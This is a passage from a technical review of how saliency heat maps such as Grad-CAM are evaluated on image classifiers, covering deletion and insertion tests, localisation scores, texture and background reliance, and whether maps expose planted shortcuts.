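Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on both 180 brain scans and 180 PASCAL VOC photographs. On the scans, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.465 and an insertion area of 0.823, against 0.515 and 0.766 for Grad-CAM++. The differences were much smaller on the photographs. HiResCAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM on both sets, as its more exact weighting would suggest.

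Ahmed and Syfullah take the result as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. Outperforming a random order is fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. If the hand is usually near the middle of the picture, a fixed order starting from the middle might also outperform a random one, without using the network. Testing such an order as a second control would show how much the heat map adds.

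The random order sometimes beats the heat map. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports the same tests on a crop disease classifier, using 200 photographs. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ narrowly beat the random order on insertion, with areas of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902, but clearly lost to it on deletion, with 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225.

Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such pictures. They may be right, but they concluded this after seeing which test the maps did better on. Their explanation implies that the network does not need the hottest region to assign the label, which matters to anyone who reads the map as showing where the decision came from.

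### Pictures unlike any in training

The leaf result may also be due to the pattern of the removed pixels. Removing pixels in random order scatters small changes over the whole picture, while removing them in heat-map order changes one connected region. When Mandal and colleagues added strong random noise to the photographs, which also scatters changes, the leaf classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 20.2%. Removing pixels in random order could therefore have lowered the probability quickly by creating a texture absent from the network's training images, even if the individual pixels mattered little.

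The main objection to covering or deleting parts of an image is that networks train on whole photographs, so their behaviour on pictures with holes may show little about how they label ordinary ones. Whatever fills the hole can also add evidence for another class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of restoring an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may call a balloon.

Petsiuk and colleagues choose the fill to suit the test. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred picture, which avoids sharp edges around the restored region. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Ahmed and Syfullah used a blurred picture for both tests, so their deletion areas are not directly comparable with those of Petsiuk and colleagues. A careful tester could try several fills and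 trust a ranking only if it stays the same for all of them.

One could also retrain the network on pictures with holes, so that such pictures are no longer unfamiliar. However, the retrained network may use different cues, and the test would then provide little evidence about the original.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues respond by giving deletion less weight where the problem is likely to be worst. On brain scans, their multi-layer method had the best insertion area, 0.847, but its deletion area of 0.510 was worse than Grad-CAM's. They blame the altered scans, since local texture matters for diagnosis and the fill destroys it. This is plausible, but as with the leaves, they are discounting the test on which their own method did badly.

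Scrambling the network avoids altering the pictures, but Binder and colleagues point out that it tends to produce implausible networks, just as covering parts of a picture tends to produce implausible pictures. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, there is good reason to run both.

### Asking for another class

A user can also change only the class, keeping the same network and picture. Grad-CAM did well on photographs with a cat and a dog, where the map moved from one animal to the other. However, most photographs contain one main object, and the classes a user wants to compare are often two possible labels for that object, such as "husky" and "wolf".

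Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned this into a measurement. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the network's two most likely classes. They took the hottest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the percentage that overlapped. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 5% on average. A method passed if a statistical test showed that its median overlap was below 50%, which is a lenient standard.

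On ImageNet photographs that the networks labelled correctly, Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. It passed on DenseNet-201 when the researchers used the last convolutional layer, but failed when they used the normalisation layer just before the final pooling.

DenseNet's pass offers limited reassurance, because a map made from its last convolutional layer leaves out most of what the classifier receives. DenseNet joins the outputs of many layers, and the last convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. Williamson and colleagues found that fewer than 20 of them were active for a typical class. They see this as an advantage, because the active ones differ between classes.

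Failing the test doesn't prove that a map is wrong. A network may use the same face as evidence for both "husky" and "wolf", and two faithful maps would then overlap heavily. The test is most informative when the evidence should lie in different places, as with two objects in one photograph or an object and a suspicious background. In other cases, a large overlap still means that the map can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

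Williamson and colleagues also propose a method, named CASE like the paper, that passed on all four networks. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen class and averages their gradients. If γ is the gradient for the chosen class and c is this average, CASE replaces γ with

γ′ = γ − (γ · c / c · c) c,

which removes the part of γ that lies along c. Then it multiplies the result by the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does with its weights.

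CASE removes what the classes share, so its maps can be expected to overlap less. Passing this test doesn't make them faithful. In the two by two example, the weights for ears and snow are (2, −1) for "husky" and (−1, 3) for "wolf". With "wolf" as the only comparison class, γ · c is −5 and c · c is 10, so CASE changes the "husky" weights to (1.5, 0.5). The map now marks the snow as evidence for "husky", although the snow lowers that score. Classes that a network confuses probably share more evidence than these two, so the problem may be rare in practice.

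Deleting the hottest 5% of pixels gave CASE no clear advantage. On ResNet-50, the probability of the right class fell by 0.141 on average with CASE and by 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On VGG-19, three of the other methods caused significantly larger drops than CASE.

### What a pass on all four tests would mean

If Grad-CAM passed all four tests on a husky classifier, we could conclude that its maps depend on the trained weights and the chosen class, and that the places it ranks highly tend to affect the score more than others. The conclusion would hold for that network, that layer and pictures like the ones in the test. Changing the layer alone can turn a pass into a failure, as DenseNet shows.

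A method can score well on these tests and still produce a wrong map for a particular picture. The published scores are averages, often over a couple of hundred pictures, and a good average can hide bad maps, including ones with heat in places that cannot affect the label, as in the masked VGG. Someone who needs to trust one map can run deletion and insertion on that picture. If the concern is that the classifier relies on snow, it is simpler to replace the snow with grass and see whether the label changes, which doesn't require a heat map.

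Even if a map passed all four tests, the classifier might not be using the right evidence. If the classifier relied on snow, a map that marked the snow could rightly pass all four. A map that marks the dog doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the dog, because a network can be trained so that its maps look right while its labels depend on something else.

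## If the heat map falls on the object, is the classifier using the right evidence?

A classifier can use the wrong evidence even when the heat map falls on the object, as the cat with elephant skin showed. A husky classifier could respond to the dog's outline, its coat texture or a tag on its collar, and an accurate heat map would fall on the dog in all three cases. Scores for the overlap between a map and an object can't distinguish these cases, and they also depend on choices unrelated to the classifier.

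### Three scores for one map

Suppose we divide a picture into a 10 by 10 grid, and the box around the husky covers 20 of the cells. Those 20 cells contain 60% of the heat, including the hottest cell, so the heat map scores a hit in the pointing game.

IoU needs a region with a definite edge, so the user has to choose a threshold and keep only the cells above it. A low threshold might keep 30 cells, 15 of them in the 20-cell box. The kept cells and the box then cover 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 cells, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. A high threshold might keep 10 cells, all in the box, which gives 10/20, or 0.5. The two scores are close, but the first region includes 15 background cells, while the second misses half the box. Only the first error is a reason to suspect that the classifier uses the background.

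The share of heat inside a box means little without the size of the box. If the husky's box covers 20 of the map's 100 cells, a map with the same heat everywhere would put 20% of it there, so 60% is three times what chance would give. If the box covered 80 cells, the uniform map would put 80% there, and 60% would mean that the heat was denser outside the box than inside it.

Selvaraju and colleagues used scores of this kind when they introduced Grad-CAM. In ImageNet's localisation test, a program has to name the object and draw a box that overlaps the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the map with at least 15% of the maximum heat and drew a box around the largest connected patch. With VGG-16, the error was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM on its modified network and 61.12% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. VGG-16 mislabelled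 30.38% of the photographs, so much of this error was unrelated to the map. About 62% of the photographs it labelled correctly also had an acceptable box.

In a modified version of the pointing game used by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and the older method c-MWP scored 60.30%. They made a map for each of the network's five most likely classes and also counted a hit when the map for an absent class stayed below a threshold, so the 70.58% is not the share of maps whose hottest point lay on the right object.

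### What an overlap score can grade

Draelos and Carin object to comparing explanation methods by how much their heat maps overlap with the object. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map, which marks the tracks, scores worse than one that wrongly marks the train. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided bounding boxes for the same reason.

A heat map should be compared with the regions the network used. Nobody can draw these by hand, and Draelos and Carin point out that anyone who could would not need explanation methods. They raise the same objection to studies in which people judge how well a map fits the object, because those people are in effect estimating the IoU by eye.

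Once we know that the method is faithful, a low score reflects the classifier and not the method. Draelos and Carin make this argument for HiResCAM on networks for which its map is exact. On their ResNet-34, the IoU was 45.6% for buses and 43.0% for trains, but 15.0% for potted plants and 12.6% for chairs. By their reasoning, the network relied more on the surroundings for plants and chairs.

That is plausible for chairs, which often stand at tables. But bicycles scored only 15.7%, and a thin frame will score low on a coarse grid even if the network uses only the frame. The share of heat inside the outline would be a better measure of a classifier than IoU, because it doesn't fall when the network relies on a small part of the object. Draelos and Carin also chose the threshold that gave the highest IoU for each class, method and network. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but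 it also makes each score a best case.

Many researchers nevertheless rank methods by localisation. The review by Eshghi and colleagues lists comparison with boxes, outlines and expert-drawn regions among the usual ways to evaluate a method. One reason is that many collections of photographs come with boxes, but none come with a record of what a network used. Overlap is also the goal for users who only want to find the object, for example to train a program to outline objects without hand-drawn examples.

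Selvaraju and colleagues give the further reason that a good explanation should separate classes, so that the map for "cat" falls on the cat and not on the dog beside it. They treat localisation as evidence that people can interpret the maps, and they tested faithfulness separately by covering patches of the picture. The objection therefore applies less to them than to anyone who treats a high IoU as proof of faithfulness.

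If we already know which region a network uses, we can fairly test a heat-map method by checking how well its maps overlap that region. A test of this kind, on the VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of the picture, exposed errors in seven methods without a proof about the trained network. Draelos and Carin therefore go too far when they write that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful.

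### The right region and the wrong cue

Even if the map is faithful and the heat is on the dog, the classifier may be using an unsuitable cue. Suppose two classifiers both get 8 points of their "husky" score from the dog. One gets 6 from the dog's outline and 2 from the texture of its coat, and the other gets the reverse. If the points fall in the same cells, the two heat maps are identical.

The cat with elephant skin comes from an experiment designed to separate these cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the surface patterns of another picture, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched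 the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's and 82.8% of VGG-16's matched the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. Of these experiments, this one came closest to producing a network that uses the right cue in the right region, if shape is the cue we want. However, the network labelled only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. We could not tell from a heat map on the cat which of the two networks produced it.

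Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that in the pictures with conflicting cues, style transfer puts the texture on the background as well as on the object, which gives texture an advantage. Because the texture covers both, these pictures also don't fully isolate the right region from the wrong one. A cleaner test would put elephant skin only inside the cat's outline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, mention an earlier study that filled silhouettes with textures in this way, but object that it left out smaller details of shape.

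Kim and colleagues also found that many of the original pictures are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, their answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so the reported preference describes a minority of their answers. The preference is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues recommend showing each cue in its own picture and measuring how high the right class ranks among all the labels.

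Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. After they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% on the 6 by 6 grid, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone.

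A large drop can also mean that the change destroyed more of the useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe each photograph by a fixed set of measurements that doesn't come from any of the tested networks. They then divide the spread between categories by the spread within them to get a ratio J. The damage done by a change is

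damage = 1 − J(changed) / J(original).

If blurring lowers J from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25, and a fair comparison uses a shape distortion that also does 0.25 damage. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

The correction may not explain the whole disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also warped the picture smoothly instead of shuffling its pieces, because shuffling creates false edges and mixes the object with its background. Even at settings not matched for damage, blurring hurt four of the five networks more than warping did. The choice of distortion therefore seems to matter as much as the correction, and it is still unclear whether the networks rely on texture or local shape. A heat map can't show which, because both cues lie on the object.

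Texture is sometimes the right cue. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour. A coat pattern may be good evidence of a dog's breed but poor evidence that something is a dog. Someone has to decide which cues are acceptable for the task, because the heat map doesn't show this.

### Heat on the background

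If a faithful heat map highlights areas outside the object, the classifier may be using a shortcut or legitimate context. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much networks depend on backgrounds, using ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, classified about 40% to 50% of complete photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

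They also cut objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds, making one set with backgrounds from the object's own class and another with backgrounds from random classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the first set correctly and 76.3% of the second. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. Because both sets used the same objects and both were pasted, the difference is a fairly clean measure of the background's effect.

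Average accuracy understates how far a badly chosen background can mislead a network. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. They also estimate that networks need the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that a network classifies the original photograph correctly but fails when the object is pasted onto a random background. This figure is probably too high, because they compared pasted pictures with untouched ones.

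*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how far apart an object and its surroundings are in meaning. The controls show the objects on plain black, plain white and random noise backgrounds.

A classifier can use the background without relying on a shortcut. Xiao and colleagues tested five ImageNet-trained networks on pictures showing only the background, and the most accurate network got 20.6% right, compared with 15.7% for the least accurate. Switching from a matching background to a random one lowered the most accurate network's accuracy by only 7.8 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the least accurate. The most accurate network got more from the background alone and was misled less when the background was wrong, which is how we would want a classifier to use legitimate context.

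Some classes have no clear distinction between object and background. A desert has no object to draw a box around, and an office is recognisable from an arrangement of desks, chairs and screens. For such classes, it would not be a concern if the heat map overlapped little with any one box.

When the heat map highlights the water around a boat, the classifier may be using legitimate context or a shortcut, depending on its task. Water is legitimate context for sorting photographs of harbours, but it is a shortcut if the classifier also has to find boats on trailers.

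### Comparing the map with human gaze

A bounding box only marks where the object is, but eye-tracking data can show which parts of it people look at, such as the eyes or mouth of a face. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 with eye-tracking data in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026). The average correlation was 0.74 for photographs of birds, 0.68 for faces showing emotions and 0.15 for chest X-rays.

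In the face images, people looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the network's heat map was strongest around the mouth and cheeks. Checking the heat map only against a box around the face would have missed this difference. But the network named 96.3% of the emotions correctly, and a mouth is reasonable evidence for a smile, so the difference doesn't show that the network used the wrong cue.

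Closer agreement with where people look doesn't make a classifier better, either. Stefani and colleagues trained two versions of a vision transformer on the X-rays, one with most of its weights fixed at their earlier values. That version's heat maps, made with a form of relevance propagation, overlapped more with human gaze on one measure (0.65 against 0.48), but their correlation with gaze was lower (−0.04 against 0.16). It was also less accurate, at 73.8% against 81.3%. Stefani and colleagues suggest that fixing the weights could give more meaningful explanations of medical images, but the lower accuracy and correlation make that hard to accept.

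Gaze is also an imperfect record of the evidence people use. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, explain that people can often recognise a scene at a glance, before they move their eyes. Their gaze then drifts towards faces and the centre of the picture, and falls on places where they expected to find something but didn't. Asking people to outline the relevant area avoids these problems, but people may not know what they relied on.

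Müller and colleagues tried both approaches with 25 people and 60 photographs. They kept the top 5% of each human map and each Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-152, and measured how much the two areas overlapped. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM overlapped by 40% with spontaneous gaze and 53% with hand-drawn outlines. Averaged over all the human tasks, the overlap was 43% for these objects, 26% for indoor scenes and 11% for landscapes.

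The choice of measure again affects whether people and the network appear to have used much the same places. For landscapes, Grad-CAM and the hand-drawn areas shared only 6% of their hottest regions, barely more than chance, but the full maps had a correlation of 0.55.

Selvaraju and colleagues report a correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM's heat maps and maps of human attention for a network that answers questions about pictures, and they call the network surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions. The human maps came from people who had to sharpen parts of a blurred picture to find the answer. The correlation is better than chance, but too weak to show that the network used the same evidence as people in most pictures.

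The unusual photographs in Müller and colleagues' study are more informative than the averages. When a lighthouse stood by the sea, Grad-CAM did not highlight the boats around it. When one stood in a city, it highlighted a car, and when one stood in snow, it missed the lighthouse. These few pictures suggest that the classifier may rely on the coastline to recognize lighthouses, which someone could test by changing the background.

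### Changing the cue and keeping the region

Replacing the snow with grass shows whether a husky classifier depends on the background. To separate the cues on the dog itself, we can also replace the texture of the coat without changing the dog's outline or the snow. The two changes should affect the "husky" score differently in each case:

| What the classifier uses | Heat is on | New background | New coat, same outline |
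|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's shape | the dog | little change | little change |
| The coat's texture | the dog | little change | score falls |
| Snow, as a shortcut | the snow | score falls | little change |
| Snow, as legitimate context | the snow | score falls | little change |

In the 8-point example, removing the coat's contribution would leave the first classifier with 6 points and the second with 2, even though their original heat maps were identical. The same test applies to a tag on the collar, where we would remove the tag, leave the dog, and see whether the score falls.

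Each change needs a control for the effects of editing. Xiao and colleagues provide a good example by pasting in backgrounds from the same class. For the coat, the control would be a texture from another husky, applied with the same technique. If both textures lower the score equally, the editing is probably the cause. If only the non-husky texture lowers it, the classifier depends on the coat.

A real classifier often uses several cues, so the results are usually a matter of degree. Cues can also substitute for each other, like the husky's two ears in the covering test, so it helps to change them together as well as separately.

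The last two rows of the table are the same because these edits can't separate a shortcut from legitimate context. To do that, we have to vary how clearly the object is visible. A keyboard can help a classifier identify a few grey pixels as a computer mouse, but the classifier shouldn't need one when it sees a large, sharp photograph of a computer mouse on a lawn. If it fails there, it depends on the keyboard even when the mouse provides plenty of evidence.

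## Can heat maps expose a shortcut nobody suspected?

Replacing the snow or removing a collar tag works only if someone already suspects that cue. A heat map might reveal a cue nobody had thought of by highlighting an unexpected part of the image. Published successes suggest this can happen, but controlled tests have mostly been less encouraging.

### Doctors and nurses

The best-known success is in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the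 nurses were women.

The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly. In their examples, the heat moved to a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and to a nurse's short sleeves.

Counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed a strong shortcut without any maps. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse gets 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses right, or 85.5% overall. The counts can't show whether the network used this shortcut, but the maps suggested that it did, because heat on the face is more consistent with a network that relies on gender than with one that relies on the coat.

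But a network that uses age or glasses could also produce heat on the face. The mistakes on female doctors and male nurses pointed to gender more directly, and comparing the network's accuracy for men and women in each profession would have exposed them without a map. The remedy also relied on counts of men and women in the training images.

Someone probably also suspected this shortcut beforehand. Selvaraju and colleagues present the experiment as an example of how biased data can perpetuate stereotypes, and doctors and nurses are an obvious pair for showing this.

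The same paper tested whether people can pick the better of two networks from explanations alone. VGG-16 was the better network, with a mean average precision of 79.09% on PASCAL VOC classification, compared with 69.20% for AlexNet. Using only pictures that both networks labelled correctly, the researchers showed 54 online workers an explanation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, where 1 means "slightly more reliable". The study did not include plain Grad-CAM.

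The workers preferred the more accurate network, but it is unclear why. Guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, even though its drawings barely change when a network's weights are random. The workers may have found VGG-16's drawings cleaner. Neither network had a known shortcut, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice one.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

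A fair test needs networks that are known to use a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such networks by adding a mark to the training images of one class (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The mark was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The networks estimated age group from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

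The researchers tested whether each network relied on the mark without using heat maps. They took unmarked pictures that the network assigned to other classes, added the mark, and measured the fraction that switched to the class that had carried the mark in training. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this fraction was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

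They then compared heat maps in three ways, using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the scrambling tests:

- The *known-signal* measure compares the shortcut network's map of a marked picture with an ideal map that colours only the mark. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the maps that the shortcut network and the normal network give for unmarked pictures. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such pictures would see nothing unusual.
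- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two networks' maps of marked pictures. A high value is bad, because the normal network's map then looks as if that network used the mark too.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. They tested pixel gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients over many noisy copies of the picture. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

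| Mark and measure | Pixel gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

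The researchers counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On that scale, the maps showed the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all. Even a perfect map of the blur would have been hard to interpret, because it would have coloured the whole background, and a viewer would probably have blamed something in the background rather than its sharpness.

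Heat on a tag is weak evidence that the network uses the tag, at least with these methods. Adebayo and colleagues compared each network's maps with the ideal tag map. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal network, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for the shortcut network. On the dog photographs, pixel gradients scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

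Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. The value of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. But the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. It is still hard to see how a user could benefit from this difference, because two normal networks might differ just as much, and someone checking a classifier usually has no second network to compare it with.

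### What people conclude from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. One of the other kinds, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The other, influence functions, ranks training pictures by their effect on a prediction. The median answers were:

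| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Shortcut network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Shortcut network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues point out that no explanation led the uninformed group to reject the shortcut network, and that only TCAV led the informed group to reject it. This slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect. In both groups, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut network one point below the normal one, while people who saw no explanation did not rate it lower than the normal one. But the shortcut network's rating with SmoothGrad was 3, the middle of the scale, and a team that felt neutral about a classifier might well use it.

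*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar gap between what a map shows and what people do with it. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The networks' maps closely resembled maps of the background alone, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98. Even so, people rejected the faulty network less clearly than they rejected networks with other faults.

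*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments with 1,150 participants, including one that asked them to find the bias in a husky and wolf classifier. SmoothGrad was the most useful of the heat-map methods tested. Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help people, so a method that does well on tests such as deletion may still do little to help someone find a shortcut.

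Some user studies don't measure whether people can detect a shortcut. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the label. These are reasonable questions about satisfaction, but a neat map over a husky could score highly on both even if the network relied on the dog's collar tag.

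### Tests that included Grad-CAM

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted marks in chest X-rays and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. The marks were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip that hid part of the lower edge. They added a mark to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, and used the same percentage in the test X-rays. Scores rose with the percentage of marked X-rays and were almost perfect at 100%, so test results alone would have made the worst networks look like the best.

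Sun and colleagues scored each explanation by how many of the mark's pixels were among the hottest 10% of the map. They used only pictures whose label changed when the mark was added or removed, so they knew the network depended on the mark. They also compared the maps with and without the mark, since the maps should differ if the label does.

They tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME and two other methods on a ResNet-50, and report that the gradient-based methods did poorly. Their clearest example is guided backpropagation, which highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the network used them. Grad-CAM is also gradient-based, but they say less about how it failed. Its coarse grid may have contributed, at least for the thin lines.

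SHAP was the best of the five methods. It estimates how much each patch of the picture contributes to the score by hiding patches in different combinations. It found the tag extremely well because, Sun and colleagues explain, one patch can easily cover a whole tag, but it struggled with the lines. They recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks, which seems sensible for small, compact marks.

Attri-Net, a network designed to explain itself, gave the most balanced results. It makes a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis only on those maps. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), shows a summary picture of the features the network uses across all patients. After training with a planted tag, the summary for an enlarged heart contained the readable text "CXR-ROOM1". Someone who had never heard of the tag could have found it there much more easily than from a warm patch on one X-ray. However,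 the method explains only networks built this way, so it can't be used to check a classifier that someone already has.

Planting a mark doesn't usually force a network to rely on it, because the network can still use the real evidence in the picture. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues, deals with this by also reassigning the labels. Suppose we relabel photographs "A" or "B" by tossing a coin and then add a mark to every "A". Nothing else in a photograph predicts its label, so a network that ignores the mark gets about 50% of new photographs right. If a network gets 95% right, it must use the mark for at least 90% of them, because guessing on the other 10% adds 5 points.

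Yilun Zhou and colleagues found that no method, including Grad-CAM on a ResNet-34, came close to putting all the importance on the planted region. They advise users to do a dry run by planting a shortcut in their own data and checking whether the method finds it. This is good advice, because a method's success with one kind of mark clearly doesn't carry over to others.

### When the cue is missing from the picture

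A user who doesn't know about a shortcut may be looking at pictures that don't contain it. In Birchfield's test with the white square, Grad-CAM worked surprisingly well even on such pictures. Its hottest point usually still fell in the corner where the square would have been, while the hottest point of the pixel gradients fell there only 56% of the time.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a shortcut that a Grad-CAM map failed to expose. A network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep. A user might conclude that the network had relied on the animal's appearance and misclassified it, when the cause was the missing patch. The paper's own method searches for the training picture that most influenced the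 prediction and marks the pixels responsible, which here were the patch.

The sheep is a single example, so Birchfield's result is better evidence of how often Grad-CAM reacts to a missing cue. But the heat map would have been of little help to a user who didn't know about the shortcut, because the heat fell on a corner of an ordinary photograph where nothing explained it. Birchfield, too, concludes that such tools catch shortcuts "only if you know to check".

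A heat map can also highlight the object while the network depends on the background. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes two networks whose maps it calls strongly concentrated. Both did about as well as guessing when shown only the object, and changing the background reversed about 74% of their predictions. One network is the more convincing example because its maps matched the objects' boxes much better than the other's did (0.50 against 0.24 on a standard score). Someone who searched that network's maps for heat in odd places would probably have missed a severe shortcut.

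### Can a program read the maps better than a person?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusions of Adebayo and colleagues and first show that the three measures are hard to interpret. On simple drawings of hearts and ovals, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but a map of random noise scored 0.965. A high score can therefore mean almost nothing unless one also knows what noise would score.

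Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used heat maps from 70 networks of each type to train a second classifier to detect whether a map came from a network that relied on the mark. The explanation method's score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

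With integrated gradients, the scores on one collection of simple shapes were 0.80 for a square in the corner, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole picture. On a second collection, of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.00. In this second collection, the classifier succeeded even on unmarked pictures from classes that had never carried the mark, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of a shortcut in the maps for those pictures.

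Heat maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it in the maps, which corrects the claim that the maps are useless when the cue is unknown. But the second classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly that shortcut, and someone who could produce those networks would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues also used very simple pictures and did not test Grad-CAM, so it is unclear how much of the result would hold for photographs of huskies.

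### Looking at thousands of maps together

Most researchers looking for shortcuts inspect heat maps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises this approach because it provides no statistical test for the whole collection. The paper's method divides each picture into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between networks by more than chance.

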